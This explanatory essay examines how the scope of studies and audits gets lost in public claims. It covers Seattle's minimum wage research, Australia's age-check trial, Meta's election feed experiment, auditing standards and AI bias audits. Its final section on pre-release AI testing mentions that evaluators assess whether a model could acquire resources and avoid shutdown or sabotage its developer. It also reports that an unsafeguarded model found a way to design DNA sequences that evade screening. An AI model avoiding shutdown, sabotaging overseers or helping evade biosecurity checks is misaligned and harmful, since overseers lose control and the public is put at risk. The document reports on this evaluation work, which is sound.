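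Reich's argument depends on how the Washington team defined a low-paid job. If a cook earning $18.50 an hour gets a raise to $19.50, a study of jobs paying under $19 counts one job fewer, even though the cook is still employed. In a booming city, many workers get such raises whatever the minimum wage is. According to Reich, single-site firms had about 6,000 fewer jobs paying under $19 in 2016 than in 2014, but about 44,000 more jobs in total.

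That comparison is weaker than it sounds, since Seattle's boom was mostly in well-paid work. In the journal version of the Washington paper, Jardim, Long and colleagues (2022) reported that about two-thirds of the net growth in jobs was in those paying over $40 an hour. They also found no significant change in jobs paying $19 to $25, the range where the cook's job should have appeared. They acknowledged that some of the apparent losses were jobs whose pay had risen above $19.

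Reich's other main complaint was that the Washington team left out most firms with several sites, because such firms often report all their staff at one address. By his count, this excluded 48% of the city's low-paid workforce. If a worker left an independent café for a better-paid job at a chain, the data would show only a lost job. The Washington team replied with a survey in which employers with several sites were more likely than others to report cutting staff. Reich pointed out that the survey had no comparison group outside Seattle.

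The comparison areas used on both sides are also open to criticism. Reich argued that nowhere else in Washington State resembles Seattle. *A Guide to New Research on Seattle's Minimum Wage*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, noted that Berkeley's synthetic Seattle relied heavily on Lee County, Florida, where the median wage is a third lower. A city growing as fast as Seattle may have no good match.

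### Five years of revisions

In October 2018 the Washington team published a second paper, *Minimum Wage Increases and Individual Employment Trajectories* (Jardim, Long and colleagues, 2018), which followed individual workers who already had low-paid jobs before an increase. This removes the problem of the cook, because researchers can see his new wage. According to the New York Times report *They said Seattle's higher base pay would hurt workers* (Scheiber, 2018), people who had been working the most hours gained an average of $84 a month after the 2016 increase. Those who had worked less gained about $4, which could be chance. The team thought that people who had not yet found a first job did worst, because fewer newcomers were entering low-paid work.

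The team also cut its original estimate of the average loss from $125 a month to $74. The 2022 version puts the fall in hours at about 7% and finds no statistically significant effect on total pay in low-wage jobs. The workers it followed were $10 to $12 a week better off. The team says its estimate for the whole low-wage market "likely overstates" the losses, and asks readers to treat the paper as an account of Seattle in 2015 and 2016.

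The most quoted claim from 2017, that the law reduced low-paid workers' earnings, did not hold up. There is still evidence that employers cut hours, but the effect is smaller than first reported, and the boom may explain some of it. Berkeley's result holds for restaurants. Weekly pay falls when employers cut hours, so the increase it found is a net gain for the average restaurant job. The result can't show whether inexperienced teenagers found it harder to get hired.

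### Whether ages can be checked and whether a ban works

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required the main social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Platforms that fail to do this face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Before the ban took effect, the government commissioned a trial of "age assurance", meaning any method of establishing a user's age, such as checking a passport or estimating age from a photograph of the user's face.

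The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certification body, ran the trial and published the results as *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025). The trial covered 48 suppliers and assessed whether the technology was "technically feasible and operationally deployable". The first of its 12 headline findings was that "Age assurance can be done in Australia privately, efficiently and effectively." The fourth was that no single solution suited every use and none was guaranteed to be effective everywhere.

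The report openly leaves aside whether Australia should require age checks. It also sets no acceptable level of accuracy, which it calls a question of policy. The team did not test whether every product worked as its supplier claimed, because its aim was to see whether each type of technology could work. For age estimation, the team considered a sample of products enough.

These limits are reasonable in a feasibility study, but they leave "effectively" without a definite meaning. Orrick's *The UK's Under-16 Social Media Ban* (2026), a law firm's guide to similar rules in Britain, cites trial data in which age estimation had false positive rates of 25% to 73% among groups under 16. A false positive here is a child whom the software passes as old enough, so a platform that used no other check would let in that share of the children in those groups. A minister who wanted to make casual sign-ups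 harder might accept the lower figure, but a parent who had heard that the technology works probably would not. Platforms can also ask for further proof when an estimate is uncertain, so the error rate of one method doesn't show how well a whole system performs.

The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* claimed more than the trial had tested. It said the trial had found the technology "effective in protecting young Australians from explicit and age-inappropriate content online", but the trial did not measure whether young people were protected. An age check protects a child only if the platform uses it, the child fails it and doesn't borrow an older friend's account, and whatever she does instead is less harmful. The trial examined the tools used in the first step, much as the larger of the two Copilot evaluations measured minutes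 saved rather than work done.

Several news outlets repeated the trial's wording. A report by the Australian Associated Press, *Social media ban no 'watertight' fix for child safety* (Wong and Giannini), said the trial had found that technology could be used "privately, efficiently and effectively" to keep Australians from inappropriate content. Its opening sentence also warned that the ban would be no "silver bullet". The National Law Review's *Age Assurance Technology Reaches Maturity* (2025) listed the findings accurately, but none of them quite supports its headline.

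Critics had been objecting since the preliminary findings came out in June. The Guardian's *Trial reveals flaws in tech intended to enforce Australian social media ban* (2025) led with the admission that the tools were not guaranteed to be effective and that face scans had given wrong results. John Pane, who chairs a digital rights group, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August over the preliminary report and its press release, according to Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Age Assurance Technology Trial final report released*. The Free Speech Union of Australia criticized the final report's analysis of privacy risks and its research ethics, and said policymakers should not rely on it. Both groups campaign on civil liberties, so their hostility is no surprise, but Pane's resignation deserves more weight than a press release from an outside group because he was involved in the project.

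By the time the final report appeared, Parliament had already passed the ban. The government could use the finding that age checks were possible to answer people who said the law was unworkable. The finding didn't address the objection that the law was unwise, because that question was outside the trial's scope.

Since December, people have made a similar mistake in the other direction. The University of Sydney's *Killing the chicken to scare the monkey* reports that the platforms have mostly relied on their own checks instead of hiring age-assurance specialists, and people frequently take this as evidence that the law has failed. It may have failed, but poor results from the platforms' checks reveal little about the products in the trial. The article suggests that the companies may want the Australian law to fail so that other countries don't copy it. They may also have found their own checks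 cheaper. The ban could work badly even if the trial was correct in finding no substantial technological obstacle.

### Facebook's feed in the 2020 election

In 2020, Meta and a group of outside academics agreed to study how Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, affected that year's US presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side. Meta paid for the research but did not pay the academics, who had final control over the content of the papers. Meta's staff handled the raw data.

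The best-known experiment tested the algorithm that decides which posts a user sees first. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues reported it in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (*Science*, 2023). They recruited about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months from late September 2020, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual feed.

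Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content but about two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. The researchers found that the feed had no significant effect on how much users disliked the other party, how far apart they were on issues or how much they knew about politics.

The study tested what happens to a person's politics when her feed changes for three months, near the end of a heated campaign, while almost everyone else's stays the same. It can't show what would happen if Facebook changed the feed for everybody, because publishers and politicians would then write different posts. It also can't show what more than a decade of algorithmic feeds had already done to American politics. Stroud and Tucker said publicly that they did not know why attitudes had not changed, and that the short period might be one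 reason.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the studies added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization". The word "alone" keeps some of the caution, but the sentence omits that the studies covered three months and a single election. *Science* leaned toward the opposite interpretation, putting the research on its cover under the title "Wired to Split".

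Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent observer. In *Independence by permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but not a model for future work with companies. The academics were independent because Meta allowed it. Wagner was more worried that outsiders "don't know what they don't know" about a platform's systems, and that the company has little incentive to tell them everything. Even an academic with full control over a paper can miss a question that only an engineer inside the company would think to ask.

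A dispute over the feed experiment showed why that matters. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta changed its algorithm in the middle of the experiment. From early November 2020, it made temporary emergency changes to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Users who kept the "usual" feed were therefore not getting it for much of the study.

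Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 in every 100 posts in the normal algorithmic feed come from untrustworthy sources, compared with 4 in a chronological feed, so the algorithm makes things slightly worse. If emergency measures cut the algorithmic feed's figure to 3, an experiment run while they are in place will correctly show that the algorithm reduces the share of untrustworthy posts. A reader who expects the same result after the measures end will be wrong.

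Guess and colleagues replied that they had already warned in their paper that a different algorithm might have produced different results. Meta said it had announced the emergency measures at the time. Both replies are fair but incomplete. Bagchi and colleagues did not show that the experiment was badly run, and their criticism bears more directly on the misinformation result than on the finding about attitudes. But readers could not have learned from a general warning about other algorithms that the algorithm did change during the study, and few people who cited the paper would have remembered a company announcement from 2020.

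### Where the condition gets lost

In these cases, the wording had often become broader before journalists saw it. The Berkeley summary extended a finding about restaurant staff to low-paid workers, and the first Australian finding used "effectively" without defining a standard for it. By then the condition was already less prominent than the claim. A press officer who shortened either one further could fairly say that she was following the researchers.

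The commissioner usually comments next, and its version has an advantage because it is short, easy to quote and released on the day of publication. The Seattle mayor's office, the Australian minister and Meta each described a finding about one part of a subject as though it covered the whole, in a way that suited them. Their opponents did the same more easily, because they only had to cite the least flattering number.

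Some reporters kept the condition by adding one word. *Study finds minimal impacts from Seattle minimum wage law* (Makings, 2017) quotes a Seattle Times summary of the Berkeley report, which said the law had "led to higher pay for restaurant workers" without affecting the number of jobs in the industry. A shop assistant in Minneapolis can tell from the word "restaurant" that the study may not be about her. Other conditions, such as a November change to the comparison group's algorithm, take too long to explain in a headline.

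"No significant effect" is especially easy to shorten to "no effect", and the shorter version was politically useful to both Seattle's mayor and Meta's Clegg. Researchers can guard against this by reporting the range of effects consistent with the data. A council member learns more from reading that the law may have added or removed a few hundred restaurant jobs than from reading that it had no effect.

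### Whether rival studies correct each other

If each side in a dispute pays for its own study, the public might expect the errors to cancel out, as they partly did with rival drug makers. Seattle is the best test of this among these cases, though the law's main supporter, not its opponents, requested the rival study there. Australia had no second trial, only critics reviewing the first one. Nobody could run a rival to the Meta experiment, because only Meta can change Facebook's feed.

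Some correction did happen in Seattle. In 2017, Reich and other critics argued that the Washington team had mistaken the effects of a boom for those of the law. They included Ben Zipperer of the liberal Economic Policy Institute, which set out its objections in *The "high road" Seattle labor market*. The team went on to publish checks for this, trim its estimates and follow individual workers, and the 2022 paper thanks Reich and Zipperer for discussions that improved it. The criticism was not the only reason for these changes, since the team had planned further work on individual workers anyway and anonymous reviewers also made suggestions.

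But the correction took nearly five years, and Minneapolis was due to vote within days. The council had two studies with apparently opposite results, and members could pick the one they liked. Even if both were right, the two studies together could not show what a $15 minimum wage would do across all industries in a different city.

The rivals also had unequal access to the evidence needed to fully check a finding. The Washington team could test Berkeley's question because it had confidential state records of each person's hours and pay. Reich used public data without hours, so he could criticise the Washington result but not rerun the analysis. In the Meta case, Bagchi and colleagues could show that the feed had changed but could not repeat the experiment under the ordinary algorithm.

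More research from the same team doesn't necessarily fill the gap either. In 2018 the Berkeley group published *The New Wave of Local Minimum Wage Policies*, which addressed the objection that Seattle was a single case by covering six cities with minimum wages above $10. The group found that a 10% increase in the minimum raised food service earnings by 1.3% to 2.5%, without significant job losses, as The Spokesman-Review reported. But the study was still about food services, so it gave a more reliable answer to the original question without addressing the Washington team's question about hours in other industries.

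Rival research teams correct each other's errors best when they study the same question with the same data. When their questions differ, readers may conclude from the disagreement that one team is incompetent or biased, or that research can't settle the matter. EconoFact's *What Does the Seattle Experience Teach Us About Minimum Wages?* more usefully called the effect of much higher minimum wages an important and unresolved question. A council could have learned more from the two Seattle teams by asking each, before the vote, what the other's result would mean if it were correct.

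## How auditors handle a scope the client has set

Auditors have rules about what they may sign when a client has decided what they examine. The profession needed these rules because companies usually choose and pay the accountants who check their claims. The Seattle mayor's office, by contrast, could describe a study of restaurants as a study of low-paid work in general without breaking any rule.

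### Who may write the criteria

Accountants in many countries follow standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). One of these, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), covers claims about anything other than past financial results, such as a firm's greenhouse gas emissions or data security. Typically, a company makes a claim, an auditor checks it against set criteria, and outside readers rely on her conclusion. Accountants use the word "assurance" for the auditor's stated degree of confidence that the claim meets the criteria.

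Before accepting the work, the auditor must decide whether the criteria are suitable, which means relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are complete only if they leave out nothing likely to affect readers' decisions, which is close to the test suggested earlier for telling a limit from a distortion. They are reliable if different auditors applying them would reach similar answers, which rules out a criterion as vague as "good customer service".

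The client may still write the criteria. An auditor can normally presume that criteria are suitable if they come from a law or from a recognised expert body with a transparent process. She must be more careful with criteria that a company designed for the engagement. These are unsuitable if the result would mislead readers, and she must warn that they serve a special purpose. Readers must also be able to see them. The IAASB suggests that auditors consider who selected the criteria, and treats the intended readers' involvement in the selection as a good sign.

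A client can also ask about only part of a subject. If a company wants assurance on a few programmes that help the environment, for example, the IAASB says it may be appropriate for the auditor to consider whether the company has bigger programmes with worse results that it isn't reporting. This advice is aimed at scopes that flatter the client, but it leaves a lot to the auditor's judgement.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

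An auditor can give two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, she does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states her conclusion positively, for example that a company's emissions figure is correct in all material respects. ("Material" roughly means large enough to matter to readers.) For limited assurance she does less, perhaps interviewing staff and comparing trends without testing the company's controls. She then says only that nothing has come to her attention to suggest that the figure is materially wrong. She must also tell readers that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. The IAASB does not define either level as a percentage.

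The level of assurance is separate from the scope. Two auditors can examine the same claim at different levels, and a client can buy reasonable assurance on a very narrow claim. But a client who can't produce the evidence for reasonable assurance isn't allowed to switch to limited assurance for that reason. If the terms change for a good reason, the auditor still can't disregard what she has already found.

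### When the client withholds evidence

Auditors have stricter rules for missing evidence. Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, sets them out for company accounts in *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), its version of an international standard. Suppose an auditor has taken a job and managers then refuse to show her a warehouse's records. If she thinks this is likely to affect her opinion, she must ask them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, she normally tells the board and looks for another way to get the evidence, such as counting the stock herself.

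If that fails, the auditor's opinion depends on how seriously an undetected error could affect the accounts. An effect is "pervasive" if, for example, it isn't confined to particular items or could affect a substantial part of the accounts.

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| She has found an error | Qualified opinion: the accounts are fair "except for" the error | Adverse opinion: the accounts are not fair |
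| She could not get the evidence | Qualified opinion: fair "except for the possible effects" of what she could not check | She withdraws or, if she can't, disclaims, meaning she gives no opinion |

An auditor who disclaims an opinion has to explain why she couldn't get the evidence she needed. She can't give a clean opinion on a single item, such as the company's cash balance, in the same report, because it would contradict her disclaimer on the accounts as a whole. IAASA requires her to write that she "was engaged to audit" the accounts, instead of the usual statement that she audited them.

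Accountants call it a scope limitation when an auditor can't get evidence she needs about the agreed subject. The term doesn't apply to something the client left out of the subject from the start, such as a warehouse. Companies mostly can't do this in their annual accounts, because the law and accounting rules determine what the accounts must include. In a voluntary engagement, a client who expects trouble at the warehouse may be able to exclude it and get a clean opinion on everything else. The auditor can object that the criteria are incomplete or that the engagement has no rational purpose, but either objection means challenging a client before she has the contract.

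### Checks without an opinion

A client can also hire a practitioner for an agreed-upon-procedures engagement, in which the practitioner carries out a fixed list of checks, such as comparing the passenger numbers an airline reported to a regulator with the airline's own records. Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), the two agree on the procedures, the client acknowledges that they suit the purpose, and the practitioner reports the findings from each one.

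The practitioner gives no overall opinion because she hasn't gathered evidence to support one. She has done the checks the client agreed to, and different checks might have turned up other problems. Her report has to say this, and that she makes no representation about whether the procedures were appropriate. She can write that she "compared" or "recalculated" figures, but her wording is restricted because phrases like "we certify" and "we verify" may mislead readers into thinking she has given assurance.

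The auditor must refuse the work if she knows of facts indicating that the listed procedures don't suit their stated purpose, for instance because the client picked them to bias readers' decisions. The international ethics code doesn't require her to be independent for this kind of work, but she must be objective, and the report has to state whether any independence rules applied.

### SOC 2 reports

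Software companies often show business customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on how the company handles data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria, in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Under American rules cited in the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), criteria count as suitable by definition if they come from a body the AICPA has designated.

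The company can't rewrite the criteria, but it chooses which categories apply. Only security is compulsory, according to *Upgrading and refining your SOC 2 report*, a guide from the accounting firm Crowe. Crowe suggests a company might be able to drop availability after moving a service to the cloud. MTLC, a technology industry association, says management should base the choice on what its customers need. The AICPA notes that the company can also apply the criteria to one division instead of the whole organisation.

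Management also writes the description of the system that the auditor examines, and can "carve out" subcontractors' services from it, according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). These choices are unlikely to mislead the intended readers of a SOC 2 report, which is meant only for people who understand the system and can spot what is missing. The risk arises when a company advertises that it has a report to people who will never read it. SOC for Cybersecurity, a separate report suitable for the general public, normally covers the whole organisation, including controls that contractors run.

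### One company, six reports

A hypothetical payroll company promises to delete former customers' records within 30 days of a request. Last year it received 1,000 requests. Staff deleted every record from the main servers on time, but an outside backup provider still holds copies of 300 of those records. The former customers want to know whether their data are gone.

| Engagement | What the company asks the auditor to cover | What she reports |
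|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | The whole promise, including backups | The company did not keep its promise |
| Limited assurance | The whole promise, including backups | Nothing came to her attention, if interviews and monthly totals gave no hint of a problem |
| Reasonable assurance, with backup logs withheld | The whole promise, including backups | No conclusion, or she withdraws |
| Reasonable assurance on a narrower claim | Deletion from the main servers | The company deleted the records from its main servers on time |
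| Agreed-upon procedures | Dates for 25 requests on the main servers | All 25 deletions were on time; no opinion |
| SOC 2, security only, backup provider carved out | The company's own security controls | The security controls worked |

All six reports could be accurate and comply with the rules. The limited-assurance auditor missed the problem because she did less work, although she would have had to investigate if anything had made her suspicious. More work wouldn't have helped with the last three. The agreed procedures, for example, missed the undeleted records because they didn't cover the backups, not because 25 is a small sample. If the same 25 checks had covered the backups, the chance of missing every undeleted record would have been about 0.7^25, or less than one in 7,000.

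The narrower assurance report could do the most harm. It rests on more evidence than the 25 checks and its conclusion is confident, so a former customer could easily overlook the words "main servers". The agreed-upon-procedures report is weaker evidence but harder to misread, because the auditor has to say that she gives no opinion and might have found more with further checks. An auditor who knew about the backups would have good reason to refuse both jobs if the company planned to show the results to former customers. She could reasonably accept either if the company's engineers only wanted to know whether a new deletion program worked.

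### HireVue's audit

People who audit algorithms often aren't accountants, and most of them don't have to follow these standards. HireVue sells software that scores recorded job interviews. In 2019 the privacy group EPIC complained to US regulators about HireVue, and critics particularly disliked the software's analysis of applicants' faces. HireVue hired ORCAA, an auditing firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, and announced the results in January 2021.

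ORCAA examined one use of HireVue's software, the ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. It consulted people with a stake in the software about what could go wrong. HireVue announced that ORCAA's audit showed its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. It also said it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments.

Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, argued in Fast Company that the audit did not support such a general claim. He wrote that ORCAA had examined only a narrow use, and not the facial analysis or the predictions of employees' performance that critics had attacked. HireVue could fairly reply that there was little point in auditing the facial analysis, since it was dropping that feature. But the announcement was meant to reassure people about the company's assessments in general, and the audit did not address many of their objections.

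In accountants' terms, ORCAA's work was closest to consulting, in which the client and practitioner agree the scope and the results are generally for the client's own use. The audit had no established criteria and no stated level of assurance. That was fine until HireVue publicised it as if it were an assurance conclusion. The IAASB asks auditors to consider beforehand whether a client intends to associate the auditor's name with a subject inappropriately. Algorithm auditors could protect themselves similarly by specifying in the contract which sentences the client may publish about the work.

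### New York's bias audits

In New York City, Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, sets the question for bias audits of automated hiring tools. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers may not use such a tool in the city without a bias audit and certain notices. An independent auditor must do the audit every year, and the employer must publish a summary.

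The main calculation is simple. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every such audit they could find, and they illustrate the arithmetic with 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The women's "impact ratio" is their rate divided by that of the most successful group:

0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

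US regulators use a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 covers only sex, race and ethnicity, and it sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has therefore complied with it, though other laws might still forbid the discrimination.

This makes the audit look like an agreed-upon-procedures engagement in which the city, not the client, chose the procedure. In such an engagement, the auditor would have to disclaim any overall opinion. The term "bias audit" suggests that the auditor has given one, and some news reports said that companies now had to prove their software was not racist or sexist. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases".

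Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits in 44 reports up to November 2024, and 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed some applicants whose race or sex was unknown, and the law leaves them out of the ratios.

Suppose that 50 people of unknown sex had also applied in the example. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and their ratio would fall to 0.53. If the tool advanced them all, the rate would be 90 out of 150 and the ratio 1.2. By this method, in the worst case, the true ratio could be below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. The missing applicants are unlikely all to belong to one group, however, and the share falls to 28% if they resemble the applicants whose details are known. Two of the six researchers work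 for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination, but the team published its data and code so that others could check the results.

The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that different companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, had posted audits of HireVue tools with identical results, which they thought probably came from the same analysis. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data instead. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which can't show how the tool treats anybody.

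The city fixed the calculation but left employers to decide whether they needed an audit. The law applies only when a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that this means the tool's output is the only factor, the most important factor or one that overrides other conclusions. An employer that gives the score the same weight as a recruiter's opinion can therefore conclude that it is exempt.

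For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit might not use a tool the law covers, or might have decided that its tool wasn't covered. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law's vague terms had left auditors, vendors and employers to define it in practice.

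Enforcement did little to correct this. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city department responsible for enforcement. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published bias audits, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

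The department agreed to most of the recommendations. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* predicts stronger enforcement, though DCI sells the bias audits the law requires and would benefit from it. Better enforcement would produce more impact ratios but wouldn't widen the question those audits answer. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) takes up a wider question separately by ordering a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

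### Audits of large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act gives the client less control over the audit's scope. Under Article 37, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must cover all the Act's due-diligence obligations, such as those on illegal content and advertising, and any voluntary commitments the company has made under the Act's codes of conduct. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold the company related consulting in the previous 12 months.

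The platform still chooses the auditor and influences what counts as compliance. For example, the Act requires platforms to handle reports of illegal content in a "timely" manner but doesn't specify a number of days. Under the European Commission's audit rules, the platform tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance.

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 reports and deals with 6,000 within two days and 9,200 within a week. It passes if the benchmark is 90% within a week, but fails badly if it is 90% within two days. The auditor doesn't have to accept the platform's benchmark. If she finds that the platform complied but has remarks on the benchmark, she can conclude "positive with comments". However, she needs some basis for proposing a different one, and auditors had little earlier practice to draw on for the first audits, published in late 2024.

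The Commission's rules require reasonable assurance on each obligation, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. This prevents a platform from hiding a failure among its successes, but readers can't tell much from the overall opinion about how serious the failures were. Platforms may remove confidential information from the published report, although regulators get the full version. Because the audits are annual, readers can check whether a better result came from faster handling or an easier benchmark, as long as the platform publishes the benchmark each time.

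### When a limited scope passes for a clearance

Whether an audit's conclusion states the limits of its scope matters more than who set them. A reader is unlikely to mistake "deleted from the main servers" for a verdict on the whole company, but she can't tell from the word "passed" alone what the audit covered. Gerchick and colleagues found that an auditor in New York used this word for tools even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. They found no published audit in which the auditor had failed a tool.

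Readers also need to see the criteria and the threshold. The payroll company's former customers would have asked about backups if anyone had consulted them, so it helps to involve the people who will rely on a report before the work starts. If that is impractical, the auditor can at least explain what the client left out and why, and say whether the client refused her any evidence. Anything the client publishes about the audit should include this information, because most people will never open the full report.

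Readers can't rely on a report's label to know what kind of review it describes. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "assurance" for a review of both how a team built an AI system and what the system does, meant largely to help the team improve. They borrow their report template from accounting, but they don't use the word to mean reasonable or limited assurance. Researchers have also proposed assurance levels for AI companies, so a buyer who sees that an AI product has "third-party assurance" would need to ask which meaning the seller intends.

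An auditor who hopes to keep a client has a reason to interpret accounting standards leniently. The standards are also much stricter about withheld evidence than about a scope that was too narrow from the start. A company that wants to look good will therefore do better to set a scope that excludes its worst records than to refuse to hand them over.

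## Tests of AI models before release and reviews of developers' risk reports

Outside evaluators who test AI models before release have fewer rules to rely on than accountants do. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, evaluators say their field has no common standards for how they work with developers or what their reports must include. The evaluator and the developer agree on the terms of each test, and the developer usually has more say.

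Some outside evaluators run the model on tasks to produce new evidence, while others review the developer's evidence and judge whether it supports the developer's conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum treats this kind of review as a form of "confirmation", in which a reviewer looks for flaws such as mistaking a lack of evidence of danger for evidence of safety.

A reviewer sees the full argument for releasing the model, which a tester may never see, but the reviewer can't learn what the model would do on a task nobody has tried. A tester can try such tasks and discover an ability that the developer missed.

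### Choices that fix what a test can find

At least seven choices limit what an outside test can find. The table shows who usually makes them, based on the Frontier Model Forum's account of its members' practices and on reports from evaluators and OpenAI.

| Choice | Who usually decides | What a poor choice can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Which risk | The developer's safety framework and the evaluator's speciality | The test misses every other kind of harm |
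| Which version of the model | The developer | The test misses changes made before release |
| With or without safeguards | The developer, sometimes at the evaluator's request | With them on, they hide abilities; with them off, nobody learns how well they work |
| What access | The developer | The test misses faults that only training records or staff could reveal |
| How many days | The developer | The test misses abilities that take time to draw out |
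| What score counts as dangerous | The developer | The same score can pass or fail |
| Who approves publication | Depends on the agreement | Readers may never see the result |

Evaluators who run their own tests have the most freedom over method, but the Frontier Model Forum advises giving outsiders access to "only the minimum information necessary".

Evaluators need a developer's permission less once a model is public. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks 12 as partnerships with the developer. The three that METR produced without company involvement all cover models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models.

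Developers' safety frameworks concentrate on extreme harms, such as help with biological weapons, and the evaluator's speciality further narrows which risks are tested. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it considered two dangers: that the model could make AI researchers more than ten times faster, and that it could acquire its own money and computers and avoid shutdown. METR did not assess misuse, biological weapons, persuasion or the effects of widespread use.

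METR also chose to leave out sabotage by a model inside the company that built it, a risk METR had assessed for the earlier GPT-5. It did so partly because it thought a convincing assessment might require much closer cooperation with the developer than it had. It had also struggled to decide which kinds of sabotage to include.

None of the outside tests described in this section would help a parent who wants to know how a chatbot treats a depressed teenager. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on self-harm and eating disorders for users under 18, but OpenAI ran those tests itself and measured the model against its own rules.

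A narrow test may be more reliable than a wider one, as long as readers know it is narrow. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that each step from testing a model to testing a whole system, and then several agents together, adds sources of variation to the result. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to state explicitly which risks and settings their results cover.

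### With and without safeguards

Developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, so outsiders often test an unfinished version, called a checkpoint. They may also test a version without some of its safeguards. OpenAI mainly safeguards its models by training them to refuse dangerous requests and by using separate filters to block such requests.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested two versions of an OpenAI model in 2026 for its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Its staff asked each version to design genetic sequences that would get past the checks DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The version OpenAI planned to release refused. The other, which had no trained refusals, set a record because it reliably found a known method, though that method would be inconvenient to use in practice.

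Both results are correct. The refusal shows what an ordinary user would get, while the record shows what someone might get if they stole the model or found a way around its refusals. If OpenAI had supplied only the first version, SecureBio could have truthfully reported that the model gave no help with the task.

Removing safeguards also limits what a test can show. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI switched off its biology filters so that they wouldn't hide what the model could do. GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-5.4 had, but GPT-5.4 had been tested with filters on, so SecureBio drew no conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse after release. SecureBio also did not systematically test whether the safeguards would withstand jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round them).

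### What score counts as dangerous

OpenAI sets its own danger levels. A model reaches the "High" level for biology if it can give a novice meaningful help towards a known severe threat. OpenAI uses four tests of laboratory skill as indicators of whether a model has reached that level, and compares the model's scores with those of human experts.

One of the four has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge and troubleshooting, and the line is 80%. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, refused many of the questions or didn't fully answer them. Its score depends on how the marker treats those 16 questions:

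- Counted as wrong: 38 ÷ 60 = 63%
- Left out: 38 ÷ 44 = 86%
- Counted as right: 54 ÷ 60 = 90%

OpenAI reports the first and third figures and relies on the third, the most cautious, because the model may have known the answers it withheld. The second figure uses the method SecureBio applies to its own tests. Astra is below the threshold by one method and above it by the other two. OpenAI's chosen method put Astra above the threshold on three of the four tests, so a developer that sets its own threshold doesn't always set a lenient one.

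The next level up, "Critical", is less settled. It covers, among other things, a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat. OpenAI admits that thresholds for its three newest tests at this level are difficult to set, and it based them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. In one test, the model predicts how mutations will affect a well-studied human protein. The threshold is 0.60, and Astra scored 0.40.

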